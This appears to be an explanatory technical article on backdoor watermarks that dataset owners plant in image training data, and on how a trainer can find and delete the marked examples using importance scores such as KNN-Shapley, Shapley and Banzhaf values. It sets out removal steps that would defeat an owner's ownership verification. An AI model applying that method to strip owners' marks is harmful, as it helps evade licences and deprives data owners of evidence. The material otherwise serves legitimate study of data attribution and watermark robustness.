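# Removing watermarks from training data, and finding marked examples with data importance scores

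## What a training-data watermark is and how it can be lost

A training-data watermark is a set of altered or added examples that an owner plants in a dataset so that any model trained on it acquires a behaviour the owner can test for later. Many public datasets have licences that permit academic but not commercial use, yet developers rarely disclose what they trained on. An owner who suspects a breach can often only send inputs to the finished model and read its outputs, so the watermark has to be detectable in the model's behaviour. A conventional watermark hidden in an image file doesn't help, because the developer releases the model but not the files.

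The watermark may not survive, because the developer holds the whole dataset, including the marked examples, and can try to find and delete them. One way to look for them is to estimate how much each training example contributes to the model and suspect the ones that contribute least.

### A worked case

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, tried the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Acting as the dataset's owner, they stamped the same small pattern (a line in some runs, a cross in others) on 10% of the training images and gave all of those images one chosen label, whatever they showed. They then trained an ordinary image classifier on the dataset. Because the pattern always appeared with that label, the classifier learned to link the two alongside its real task. The cross barely affected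 accuracy on normal photographs, which was 91.92%, compared with 92.13% for a classifier trained without marks. When the researchers added the cross to new photographs, the classifier gave the chosen label every time.

That last figure is called the *watermark success rate* and is the share of test inputs on which the suspect model gives the planted response. Security researchers call the hidden link a backdoor. They first studied it as a form of sabotage, but the owner here uses it for a different purpose.

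### The verification test

The owner uses a statistical test to judge from the model's answers whether it was trained on the marked data. Li and colleagues queried the model with 100 new images from outside the chosen class, showing it each image once plain and once with the pattern added. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to the chosen label each time. The null hypothesis is that the pattern raises this probability by no more than a fixed margin τ, which they set at 0.2. The p-value is the chance of a rise at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. The owner rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05. For the cross on CIFAR-10, the average rise was 0.99 and the p-value was about 10⁻¹³². The p-value was 1 for a model trained on unmarked data, and also for a model trained on marked data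 but tested with the wrong pattern. The test is weaker when the model returns only a label. In several such runs on ImageNet, a harder photograph collection, the p-value was between 0.01 and 0.02.

The mark need not survive intact for this to work. Li and colleagues derived a condition under which the owner can reject the null:

√(m − 1) · (W − β − τ) > t · √(W − W²)

Here m is the number of test images, W the watermark success rate, β an upper limit on the probability that the model gives the chosen label for plain images, and t the t-distribution cut-off for the chosen significance level. With 100 images, τ at 0.2, β at 0.05 and a 5% level, the inequality holds once W passes roughly one third. Making the test fail therefore requires removing most of the watermark's effect, since the test would still succeed if the success rate fell from 100% to 50%.

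The null hypothesis is about the model's behavior, so testing it doesn't directly establish what the model was trained on. Li and colleagues say that the model was trained on the marked dataset "if and only if" the null hypothesis is rejected, which is too strong in both directions. Rejection is evidence of training on the dataset only if models that weren't trained on it don't react to the pattern, and a forger may try to make one react. Failure to reject doesn't show that the dataset went unused, because a trainer who deleted every marked example from it would produce the same p-value as one who never used it. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026), which applies the approach to language models, concludes more cautiously that a small p-value means the model's owner *likely* trained on the data.

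*Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking* (2020) compared the probabilities for plain and marked images in this way, and *X-Mark* (2026) still does much the same for medical scans. When the training data has hardly any labels, the owner has to compare a different quantity. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) deals with models that turn an image into a list of numbers instead of naming a class. The owner measures how similar the outputs are to one another, first for a varied set of plain images and then for the same images with the pattern added.

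### Marking a dataset and marking a model

The technique was originally meant to let a company that sells a trained model recognise copies of it. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) collected 100 abstract images, gave each a random label (one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile") and mixed them into the training data, two per batch. The marked classifiers returned the assigned label for all 100 images. Unmarked classifiers did so for 7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, about what guessing would yield.

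Their test doesn't use a p-value. The owner's claim succeeds if the model's outputs match the owner's list on all but a small fraction of the images. The owner publishes a cryptographic commitment beforehand, a sealed record that nobody can read or alter, so that nobody can write a list to fit the model after seeing it. The basic scheme also needs an honest judge, because opening the record reveals the images, and anyone who has them can retrain the model so that its outputs no longer match the list.

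A mark of this sort helps to establish who built a model, whereas the marked CIFAR-10 photographs help to establish who used a dataset. A model's builder controls the training and can write a signature straight into the parameters or add a term to the training objective, but a dataset's owner can only change examples. Li and colleagues point out that a method built for datasets can protect models too, since a model's builder can also plant examples. Many methods built for models, however, are unavailable to a dataset's owner.

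*Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) also includes marking a model's outputs, for example by hiding a statistical signature in the text it generates. If somebody trains a new model on that text, the signature becomes a mark on training data and may leave a trace in the new model, which researchers call radioactivity.

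### Kinds of mark

*Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the first study to use importance scores to look for watermarks, divides them into two types by how the owner plants and tests them. In a *pattern-based watermark*, many examples share one added pattern and one chosen label, and the owner tests with new inputs that carry the pattern. The study used altered pixels in the corner of an image and the word "TEST" blended into photographs of faces. An *instance-based watermark* is a set of images with assigned labels. The images are usually unrelated to one another and to the rest of the dataset, and the owner tests with those same images. For this type, the study reused the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues.

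With a pattern-based mark, the owner can make as many test inputs as they like, but the marked examples all have something in common. With an instance-based mark, the model must memorise each picture separately, and the owner can test only with the pictures that were added to the training data. But someone who discovers a few of those pictures learns nothing about the others, which is why Adi and colleagues chose them at random.

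Both designs usually involve plainly wrong labels, so a careful person checking the files could notice a frog labeled "dog". A *clean-label mark* is a marked example whose label is still correct. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, describes several ways to make one, though it also applies the term to some schemes that change labels. In domain watermarking, the owner finds an unusual style of image that ordinary models misclassify and plants examples that teach a model to classify such images correctly. Correct answers on these images are then evidence that a model was trained on the data, and the model makes no planted errors that a third party could exploit. Radioactive data, the method that gave us the term radioactivity, shifts the features of ordinary images very slightly without changing their labels, and the owner looks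 for that shift in the trained classifier. The survey also reports clean-label marks for text and audio, and related schemes for three-dimensional point clouds and program code, but most of the work concerns images.

### Who has access to what

Whether a mark survives depends heavily on who wants it gone and what that person holds.

| Party | Marked examples | Training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
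| Dataset owner | Knows which they are | No access | Usually queries only |
| Trainer | Holds them, mixed in with the rest | Full control | Full control |
| Thief of a finished model | None | No access to the original run | A copy, or an imitation built from its answers |
| Auditor or judge | Those the owner reveals | No access | Queries, sometimes the parameters |

Tests that need only queries to the model are called *black-box*, and those that need its parameters or other internals are called *white-box*. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on dataset auditing, also assumes that the trainer has a small set of clean data for the same task, which in its experiments was 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A trainer needs trustworthy data like this to measure how useful other examples are.

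A thief is in a weaker position than the trainer because the thief doesn't have the original dataset and so can't delete marked examples from it. This applies to both kinds of thief that Lederer and colleagues describe, a customer who obtains a legal copy and redistributes it against the licence, and an attacker who queries a paid service and trains an imitation on the replies. Searching for marked examples with importance scores is therefore a method for the trainer. It threatens a dataset's owner far more than a company protecting its own model, because that company is the trainer and wants to keep the mark. Wu and colleagues' work doesn't entirely fit this distinction, since they took a mark designed to protect a model's builder and treated the trainer as the one who wants to remove it.

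### Three points of loss

Shao and colleagues sort attacks by when they happen. Before training, the trainer can blur or denoise every image to try to remove the pattern, or generate a synthetic dataset that resembles the original and train on that. During training, the trainer can limit how much the model learns from any single example, or use a procedure that separates suspicious examples so that the model learns less from them. After training, a trainer or a thief can retrain or prune parts of the model. Either can also leave the parameters alone and interfere with the answers, for instance by refusing queries that look like an owner's test. Lederer and colleagues call this last kind of attack invalidation, because the mark is still in the model but the owner cannot demonstrate it.

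None of the six treatments that DATABench applies before training deletes the marked examples. Shao and colleagues explain in a footnote that such deletion "arguably achieves data protection", since the model then never trains on the protected data. That would be right if every protected example were marked, but in the CIFAR-10 case only one image in ten was. A trainer who deleted exactly those images would keep the other nine tenths of the owner's work and also pass the verification test.

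The trainer can use importance scores to choose which tenth of the data to delete. An importance score estimates how much one training example contributes to a model's performance, or to one of its outputs. The most direct way to get one is to train the model with and without the example and compare the results on a validation set of ordinary, unmarked examples held back from training. Other scores average an example's contribution over many smaller training sets, or estimate it without any retraining. A clear photograph of a ship helps the model recognise other ships, so it should score well. An abstract swirl labelled "automobile" doesn't help the model on the validation set, so it should rank near the bottom, where the trainer starts deleting. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a trainer can always remove watermarks. That conclusion depends on marked examples being useless for the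 ordinary task, which is plausible for the swirl but much less so for a clean-label mark.

### Two senses of detection

Researchers use the word "detection" for two tasks that have little in common. One is finding the marked examples in a dataset, a problem for the trainer that has been studied extensively, much of it in research on backdoor attacks. The other is finding out afterwards that somebody removed them, which the owner needs to do when a verification test fails. Researchers have studied this second task far less. The clearest results on detecting removal are for single images that once carried an invisible watermark, where the investigator can examine the processed image.

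Owners can often detect that an image has been through watermark removal. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, aiming to flag no more than 1% of clean images by mistake. Each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. Of 750 outputs checked more closely from five of the methods, only one had lost its watermark, stayed faithful to the original and escaped the detector. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) covered 23 kinds of processing, using only 100 processed training images for each, and caught between 83% and 88% of processed images on average at the same false-alarm rate. Both studies assume that the investigator knows the removal method and can produce samples of its output. Yang and colleagues add that if no trace of removal is found, the cause of a failed watermark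 test remains uncertain, because innocent processing in transit can also damage a watermark.

These results probably do not carry over to deleted training examples. An image remover leaves traces because it rewrites the image. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, under idealised assumptions, a remover could leave no trace if its output exactly matched the distribution of clean images. Deletion comes close to that ideal because the trainer has not altered the remaining examples, and the owner sees only a model. The owner can still look for the influence of the unmarked examples. Some auditing methods need no planted signal and instead check whether a model is suspiciously confident on the owner's data, compared with similar data it has not seen. Shao and colleagues note that a trainer cannot simply remove the features these methods rely on, because the model needs them to perform its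 task, though a trainer can weaken the connection between the model and its specific training examples.

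## Choosing and computing an importance score

Importance scores differ in which subsets of the training data they compare and in how they avoid training a separate model on each subset. Let D be the training set and N the number of examples in it. The utility function U(S) is the validation performance of a model trained on a subset S of D. Performance is usually measured by accuracy, but a trainer who cares about one particular output can instead use the probability that the model assigns to that output.

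### Dropping one example

The leave-one-out score of an example z is the performance lost when the trainer drops z from the full dataset:

LOO(z) = U(D) − U(D without z)

A positive score means the example helps. Computing it exactly for every example takes N extra training runs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if one run took ten minutes, the calculation would take almost a year.

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out score from a single trained model. The reasoning is that training has brought the parameters θ to a point where the average loss is as low as possible, and that dropping one example shifts this point slightly. The example's gradient gives the direction of its pull on the parameters. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines how far they move in response. If ℓ(z, θ) is the loss on z and L_val the loss on the validation set, dropping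 z raises the validation loss by approximately

(1/N) · ∇L_val(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Wu and colleagues estimate that the calculation takes on the order of Np² + p³ operations for a model with p parameters. With a million parameters, the second term alone is 10¹⁸. An approximation that Koh and Liang proposed in 2017 reduces this to the order of Np operations, which is still a lot for a large network. The derivation also assumes that the loss surface is bowl-shaped and that training has converged. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that these conditions rarely hold in modern deep learning.

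Even a perfect estimate would share the main weakness of leave-one-out, which is that removing one example from a large, redundant dataset changes little. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10 and recorded how strongly each model gave the wrong label for a poisoned test image. Discarding up to half of the training data at random made no difference, so discarding a single example could hardly make any. The data had a visible effect only in subsets of about 10% to 50% of the full size. Marked examples are redundant in the same way. If an owner has stamped 5,000 images with the same cross, removing one leaves 4,999 from which a model can learn the same link.

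### Averaging over subsets

The Shapley value avoids this problem by testing an example in subsets of every size, including small ones where little else can take its place. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Here the participants are training examples and the proceeds are the model's performance:

Shapley(z) = (1/N) · Σ over all S not containing z of [U(S with z) − U(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

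The binomial coefficient C(N − 1, |S|) counts the subsets of the same size as S. The formula therefore averages z's contribution over all subsets of each size, and then averages over the N possible sizes. Equivalently, one can add the examples one at a time, record how much performance changes when z is added, and average that change over all possible orders.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The scores add up to the performance with the full dataset minus the performance with no data, examples that always contribute equally get equal scores, and an example that never changes performance gets zero. The fourth condition, additivity, is the most useful in practice. Because of it, a training example's score on a whole validation set is the average of its scores on each validation point, so a trainer can compute those scores separately.

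The difficulty is the number of subsets, since each requires its own trained model. Five examples have 32 subsets, twenty have about a million, and 10,000 have roughly 10³⁰¹⁰. Sampling random orders of the examples reduces the number of models, but still leaves too many to train. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard guarantee that (r²/2ε²) · log(2N/δ) random orders are enough to keep every error below ε with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of examples and r is the range of possible contributions. For 1,000 examples, an accuracy between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, this comes to about 2,000 orders and two million training runs. An error of 0.1 would also make the scores useless, because 1,000 scores that add up to at most 1 have an average of at most 0.001, a hundredth of the error.

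Practical versions approximate the Shapley value. Truncated Monte Carlo Shapley (TMC-Shapley) samples random orders of the training examples and estimates each example's score from the average over those orders. Gradient Shapley (G-Shapley) replaces each retraining with a single gradient step on the new example. Wu and colleagues found that both methods could handle about a thousand examples with simple models but didn't finish in reasonable time on larger datasets or deep networks.

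### The nearest-neighbour shortcut

KNN-Shapley gets round the retraining by scoring the examples for a different, much simpler model. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier has no real training phase. It stores the examples, finds the K stored ones most similar to a new input, and lets them vote on its label. Jia and colleagues measured its performance on a validation point by the share of the K votes that go to the correct label:

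U(S) = (1/K) · (number of the K nearest examples in S whose label is correct for the validation point)

If S contains fewer than K examples, the missing votes count as wrong. For this utility, Jia and colleagues found an exact formula for the Shapley value that needs no averaging over subsets. Sort the training examples by distance from the validation point, nearest first, and let mᵢ be 1 if the label of the i-th example matches that of the validation point and 0 otherwise. Then, provided that N is at least K,

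s_N = m_N / N

sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / K] · [min(K, i) / i]

The calculation starts with the farthest example and works inwards. The second line comes from replacing example i + 1 with example i in a subset. If the subset already has K members closer than both, the replacement changes nothing, because neither example is among the K nearest. Otherwise it makes a difference of (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K, which is zero when the two examples have the same label. Averaging over all subsets with the Shapley weights multiplies this difference by min(K, i)/i.

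With K = 2 and five training examples, of which the first, second and fourth have the right label, the fifth scores 0/5 = 0. The fourth scores 0 + (1/2)(2/4) = 0.25, and the third scores 0.25 − (1/2)(2/3) = −0.083. The second scores −0.083 + (1/2)(2/2) = 0.417, and the first gets the same score because its label is also right.

| Example, nearest first | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
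| Label matches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.417 | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The KNN-Shapley scores add up to the performance of the full set, which is 1 because the two nearest examples both vote correctly. The third example scores below zero because it replaces the fourth as one of the two nearest in four of the 16 subsets of the other examples. These four subsets contain the fourth example and exactly one of the first two.

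For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the leave-one-out score is (mᵢ − m_K₊₁)/K for the K nearest examples and 0 for all others. The mislabelled third example and the correctly labelled fourth therefore get the same score, so a trainer who deletes the lowest-scoring examples can't use it to choose between them. If the third label had also been correct, all five scores would have been 0, even though the classifier's answer was entirely correct.

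The fifth example is also mislabelled, yet its KNN-Shapley score is exactly 0, because the utility treats missing votes as wrong, so adding a wrong vote to a small subset does not lower the utility. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, corrected this by dividing by the number of votes actually cast and giving an empty set the accuracy of random guessing. With ten classes, their formula gives the five examples scores of 0.447, 0.447, −0.178, 0.280 and −0.095, so both mislabelled examples now score below zero. The corrected version detected mislabelled data better on most of the datasets they tried, with the same amount of computation.

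That cost is mainly sorting. It grows as N log N for each validation point, and the real model plays no part in it.

| Score | Training runs of the real model | Other computation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, exact | N + 1 | Little |
| Influence function | 1 | About Np operations with approximations |
| Shapley value, exact | About 2 to the power N | Little |
| Shapley value, sampled | Grows as N log N for a fixed error | Little |
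| KNN-Shapley | None | N log N per validation point, plus extracting features |

On a single machine with K = 1, Jia and colleagues scored all of CIFAR-10 against one validation image in 0.78 seconds. One million ImageNet photographs took 11.34 seconds, and ten million Flickr photographs took 203.43 seconds. At these rates, a validation set of 1,000 images would take about 13 minutes for CIFAR-10 and a little over three hours for ImageNet. They sped this up three to five times with locality-sensitive hashing, which places similar images in the same bucket and so avoids sorting the whole dataset. The program can keep the error below ε by finding only the nearest K or 1/ε examples, whichever is more, and giving all the others a score of zero.

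### What the theorems establish

Wu and colleagues proved several results in favour of the Shapley value over leave-one-out. The first concerns whether a score predicts how useful an example would be alongside other data. They call a score v order-preserving for two examples a and b with different scores if

[v(a) − v(b)] · E[U(T with a) − U(T with b)] > 0

where T is a random dataset and E the average over its possible contents. In other words, the example with the higher score is also the one that would help more, on average, if the trainer added it to fresh data. For a nearest-neighbour classifier and one validation point, they show that KNN-Shapley has this property for every pair of examples. Leave-one-out has it only when both examples are among the K nearest. The result requires that T can contain points farther from the validation point than those in the dataset, which is a mild condition.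 The published proof deals with pairs in which one label is right and the other wrong, and those are the pairs that matter for finding bad examples.

This advantage is limited. With several validation points, the guarantee applies only if the two examples rank in the same order for every point. That will rarely happen in a dataset with many classes, since a photograph of a ship may help the model classify ships but not frogs. The theorem also covers only nearest-neighbour classifiers, so it doesn't guarantee the right order for the neural network the trainer wants to clean up.

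The second result concerns learning algorithms that limit the effect of any single example. A training procedure is differentially private if replacing one example barely changes the probabilities of the possible resulting models. Two numbers, ε(N) and δ(N), set the limit for a training set of size N, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Wu and colleagues combine them into

ε′(N) = e^(cε(N)) − 1 + c · e^(cε(N)) · δ(N)

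where c is the number of single-example changes that separate the two training sets. They then bound the leave-one-out scores by ε′(N − 1) and the Shapley values by the average of ε′(1), ε′(2), …, ε′(N − 1). They state the theorem as a limit on the largest score, but the proof limits the difference between any two scores. Because privacy protection is usually weaker on small datasets, the average is larger than its last term, and so the limit for the Shapley value is looser.

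A third theorem makes the same comparison for stable learning algorithms. An algorithm is stable if removing one of N examples changes the loss on any input by at most C/N, for some constant C. Two leave-one-out scores can then differ by at most C/(N − 1), and two Shapley values by at most C(1 + log(N − 1))/(N − 1). With 10,000 examples, the limit for Shapley values is about ten times the limit for leave-one-out scores.

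The theorems don't prove Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the Shapley value has a better chance of telling good data from bad. They give only upper limits on the differences, so all the Shapley values could be identical without violating either theorem. Showing that the Shapley value separates examples better would require a lower limit on the differences between Shapley values, or at least the actual rate at which they shrink.

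Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, provide such a rate for a simplified setting. They consider many owners who pool their datasets, and assume that the utility depends smoothly on the average features of the pooled data. One owner's dataset stays fixed while the number of owners, I, grows. Its Shapley value then approaches

(nᵢcᵢ / n̄) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

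where nᵢ is the size of the owner's dataset, n̄ the average size, and cᵢ a measure of how far the dataset differs from the rest in a direction that affects performance. The sum in brackets grows like log I. As long as cᵢ isn't zero, the Shapley value really does shrink as log I / I, and not merely at most that fast.

But the factor with the logarithm is the same for every owner, so it scales all the scores equally. By the same analysis, adding the owner's data to a pool of k others changes performance by roughly nᵢcᵢ/(kn̄). Setting k to I − 1 gives the leave-one-out score, which to a first approximation ranks the owners in the same order as the Shapley value. In this setting, then, the Shapley value's advantage is that its scores are larger, which helps only if measurement noise would otherwise hide the differences between owners. The smoothness assumption also excludes many of the complicated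 training procedures used in practice, as Tamine and colleagues acknowledge.

### A weak match with the reference value

If KNN-Shapley is a stand-in for the Shapley value of the real model, the two should rank examples similarly. Wu and colleagues tested this in an appendix and found that the rankings matched poorly. They used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, some of them adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The validation set was 100 adversarial examples, so adversarial training images should have been especially valuable. They computed reference Shapley values for a network with three hidden layers, using a slower sampling method with proven error limits, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from KNN-Shapley.

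The rank correlation with the reference was 0.08 for KNN-Shapley and 0.024 for G-Shapley, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The G-Shapley result is indistinguishable from chance. TMC-Shapley couldn't finish within a week. When Wu and colleagues sorted the examples into a hundred groups by reference value and compared group averages, the correlation rose to 0.22 for KNN-Shapley and stayed at zero for G-Shapley. They conclude that neither method may preserve the exact order, though KNN-Shapley captures the broad pattern better.

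Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the reference values, which are themselves estimates. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) computed Shapley values for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed used in training, and the rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.038. If the reference values for MNIST were equally noisy, even the true Shapley values would correlate with them at only about 0.2, the square root of 0.038. Wu and colleagues don't report how well their reference agrees with a second run, so it's hard to know how much of the mismatch this noise explains. Another part of the mismatch arises because KNN-Shapley takes the features as given and ignores whatever an example contributes to learning them.

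A low rank correlation matters less if the aim is only to find a small number of bad examples. Suppose that a fraction p of the examples is bad, that both rankings put all of these at the bottom, and that the rankings otherwise agree only by chance. Their correlation is then 3p(1 − p), which is 0.27 with 10% bad examples and 0.09 with 3%, even though the score finds every bad example. The correlation depends mostly on the order of the other examples, which is irrelevant to a trainer who wants to delete the marks.

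This shows that a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with good detection, but not that KNN-Shapley detected adversarial images well in this experiment. Wu and colleagues don't give the proportion of adversarial images. If it was half, and both KNN-Shapley and the reference score had separated the two kinds of image perfectly, their correlation would have reached 0.75. A correlation of 0.08 would then mean that at least one of them didn't separate the images perfectly.

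The better reason to expect KNN-Shapley to find bad examples is that it gives a low score to an example that lies close to validation images with different labels. A frog labelled "dog" gets a low score for this reason, whatever its Shapley value for the neural network. When Wu and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, they found the wrong labels sooner with KNN-Shapley than with TMC-Shapley, G-Shapley or leave-one-out.

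A more faithful estimate of the network's Shapley value might not be an improvement. Wang and Jia changed 10% of the labels in several datasets and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest scores, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. When they estimated Shapley values by retraining a network, 15% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images and 13.5% of the flagged MNIST images had changed labels. The method did far better on some small tabular datasets, reaching 65% on one about fraud. For image networks, noise in training seems to hide most of the signal that Shapley values should provide.

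KNN-Shapley is therefore good at detecting labels that differ from those of similar examples. There is much less reason to trust its scores for correctly labeled marked examples, or for images unlike any in the validation set.

### Features and validation data

Nearest neighbours are only informative if distance reflects what the images show. Comparing raw pixels works badly, since two photographs of the same ship can differ in almost every pixel. Wu and colleagues therefore ran each image through a network already trained on other data, usually MobileNet trained on ImageNet, and measured distances between the resulting features. Jia and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour classifiers work reasonably well on such features. On CIFAR-10, these classifiers were 80% to 83% accurate, depending on K, compared with 87% for logistic regression on the same features. With K = 5, they were slightly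 more accurate than logistic regression on ImageNet (84% against 82%) and on the Flickr photographs (98% against 96%).

The network that supplies the features should not have been trained on the dataset under examination. Wu and colleagues give the theoretical reason that the scores would otherwise leave out what each example contributed to the features, and so would no longer be proper Shapley values. A more practical problem arises when the dataset is watermarked. A network trained on frogs stamped with a cross and labelled "dog" learns to classify stamped frogs as dogs, so its features may place them among the real dogs, where their label looks correct. A network trained on other data is more likely to treat the cross as a small blemish and place the stamped frogs among ordinary frogs, where their label differs from those around them.

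The choice of outside network seems to matter little, at least for everyday images. Wu and colleagues repeated their MobileNet experiments with ResNet18, VGG11, Inception-V3 and EfficientNet B7. KNN-Shapley gave similar results with all five networks, while leave-one-out scores on the same features did about as well as random choice. But these are all general-purpose image classifiers, so the comparison gives little evidence about medical scans or other material unlike their training data.

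Even with good features, importance scores can favour some classes over others. Jia and colleagues scored photographs of dogs and fish, and the dogs scored higher. The training fish were closer to the test dogs than the training dogs were to the test fish, so the fish were more likely to mislead the classifier. The labels did not cause the difference. A trainer who deletes the lowest scorers from such a dataset would delete too many unmarked fish. Comparing each example with others of the same label would reduce this problem, but it would also hide a class that is mostly marked.

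The validation set matters at least as much as the features, because it determines which examples count as useful. In the experiment with adversarial digits, altered images were expected to score higher than ordinary ones because the validation set contained only altered images. Wu and colleagues also scored 1,000 MNIST digits by how much they helped with USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Training only on the digits with positive scores raised accuracy on USPS from 31.7% to 47%, although the discarded digits were perfectly good examples of MNIST.

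A trainer looking for watermarks needs validation data that is both clean and representative. If the validation data contains marked examples, marked training examples help predict them and so score higher. If it lacks a legitimate kind of image, good training examples of that kind score low because there are no similar validation images for them to help predict, and they may be deleted along with the marked ones. An outside auditor may have trouble meeting either requirement, since the obvious source of validation data is the dataset that may itself contain watermarks.

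### Later scores

Several later methods keep the nearest-neighbour classifier but change how it votes. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) lets every example within a fixed distance of the validation point vote. The exact Shapley value then depends on the rest of the dataset only through three counts, so the program needn't sort the examples, and the running time grows in proportion to N. Results on 13 datasets were comparable to those of the original method.

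Their main motive was privacy. An example's score depends on the other examples, so someone who sees the scores can sometimes infer whether a particular record is in the dataset. Wang and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on KNN-Shapley. Its success ranged from about 0.5 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three counts are easier to protect with random noise than a long recursion is. Such protection could matter to an auditor who wants to publish scores as evidence without exposing the data behind them.

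The classifier can also give closer neighbours more weight. Jia and colleagues' exact method for scoring this version takes time that grows as N to the power K, which is impractical for large datasets. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) modifies the classifier's set-up to make the calculation efficient. Weighting may help little with image data, though. Jia and colleagues found that weighted and unweighted scores were nearly the same on the dog and fish photographs, because in a space with thousands of features even the nearest neighbours are far away and get similar weights.

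Data Banzhaf returns to the real model and changes the average. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to every subset size, so the few very small and very large subsets each count heavily. The Banzhaf value, which is also borrowed from the theory of cooperative games, gives every subset the same weight:

Banzhaf(z) = (1 / 2^(N−1)) · Σ over all S not containing z of [U(S with z) − U(S)]

Unlike Shapley values, Banzhaf values don't add up to the performance of the full dataset, but this doesn't matter if only a ranking is needed. Their advantage is that no single noisy measurement has much effect on them. Wang and Jia define a safety margin as the smallest disturbance to the measured performances that could reverse the order of two clearly distinguishable examples. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin in a broad family that includes both leave-one-out and the Shapley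 value. For ten examples, the margins of leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf are in the ratio 1 to 5.8 to 16. On the CIFAR-10 images where Shapley rankings from different runs had a correlation of 0.038, Banzhaf rankings had a correlation of 0.856.

The Banzhaf value also takes less computation to estimate. The trainer trains models on random halves of the data, then scores each example by taking the average performance of the models that included it and subtracting the average performance of those that didn't. Every model contributes to every score, and the number of models needed for a given error grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. But a stable ranking isn't always accurate. In the tests with changed labels, Banzhaf found the most errors on six of 13 datasets, and on the fraud data it was right about 47% of the examples it flagged, compared with 65% for the Shapley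 value.

Lin and colleagues also train models on random subsets, but they vary the subset size and then fit a regression that predicts each model's behaviour from the examples in its subset. The regression favours solutions in which most examples have no effect. If only k examples matter, the number of models needed grows as k log N, which is far less than N when k is small. The estimated effect of each example, called the average marginal effect, equals the Shapley value if the trainer draws the share of data to include uniformly between 0 and 1. The trainer can reuse the same models to score examples for a different output. The assumption that few examples matter suits a small set of marked examples better than a pattern added to a tenth of the dataset.

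For large models, even a few hundred training runs are out of the question, and the most active line of work draws its estimates from a single run. Deng and colleagues study methods that follow an example's effect through training. Suppose the example z takes part in the parameter update at step t, and training ends at step T. Leaving it out of that update changes the loss on a validation point by approximately

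ηₜ · ∇ℓ(val, θ_T)ᵀ · [product over later steps s of (I − ηₛHₛ)] · ∇ℓ(z, θₜ)

where η is the learning rate, I the identity matrix and H the Hessian at each step. The gradient on the right is the push that z gave to the parameters. The product describes how later updates amplified or dampened that push, and the gradient on the left converts what remains into a change in loss. Unlike influence functions, the formula doesn't assume that training has converged.

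The method assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's updates. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions' estimates with the effects of actually retraining without the example. For GPT-2, the AdamW version raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84, depending on the learning rate. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. For a small image network trained at a high learning rate, it was only 0.09 even with the correction. Errors build up over the remaining training steps, so the estimates are most reliable for examples that the model saw near the end of training.

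Most of these correlations are much higher than the 0.08 for KNN-Shapley, but they measure accuracy on a different task. Deng and colleagues estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one update, while a trainer who deletes a marked example removes it from every pass through the data. They also cite a 2025 method that computes a form of the Shapley value during a single training run, and say its techniques helped extend this kind of analysis to models of modern size. All of these single-run methods need access to the training process, which most outside auditors don't have.

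## Using the scores to find marked examples

To look for a watermark, a trainer scores every training example against unmarked validation data. KNN-Shapley gives each example one score per validation image, and the trainer normally averages these. The trainer then sorts the examples by score, inspects them from the lowest upwards and deletes those that seem planted. A less careful trainer deletes the lowest-scoring tenth or fifth without looking.

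An image with a pattern-based mark scores low because it still resembles its old class but carries another label. Consider a frog stamped with a small cross and labelled "dog", in a dataset of 10,000 images with about 1,000 in each of ten classes. It follows from the KNN-Shapley recursion that, for one validation image, the i-th nearest training example scores

sᵢ = mᵢ / i − Σ over j > i of mⱼ / [j(j − 1)]

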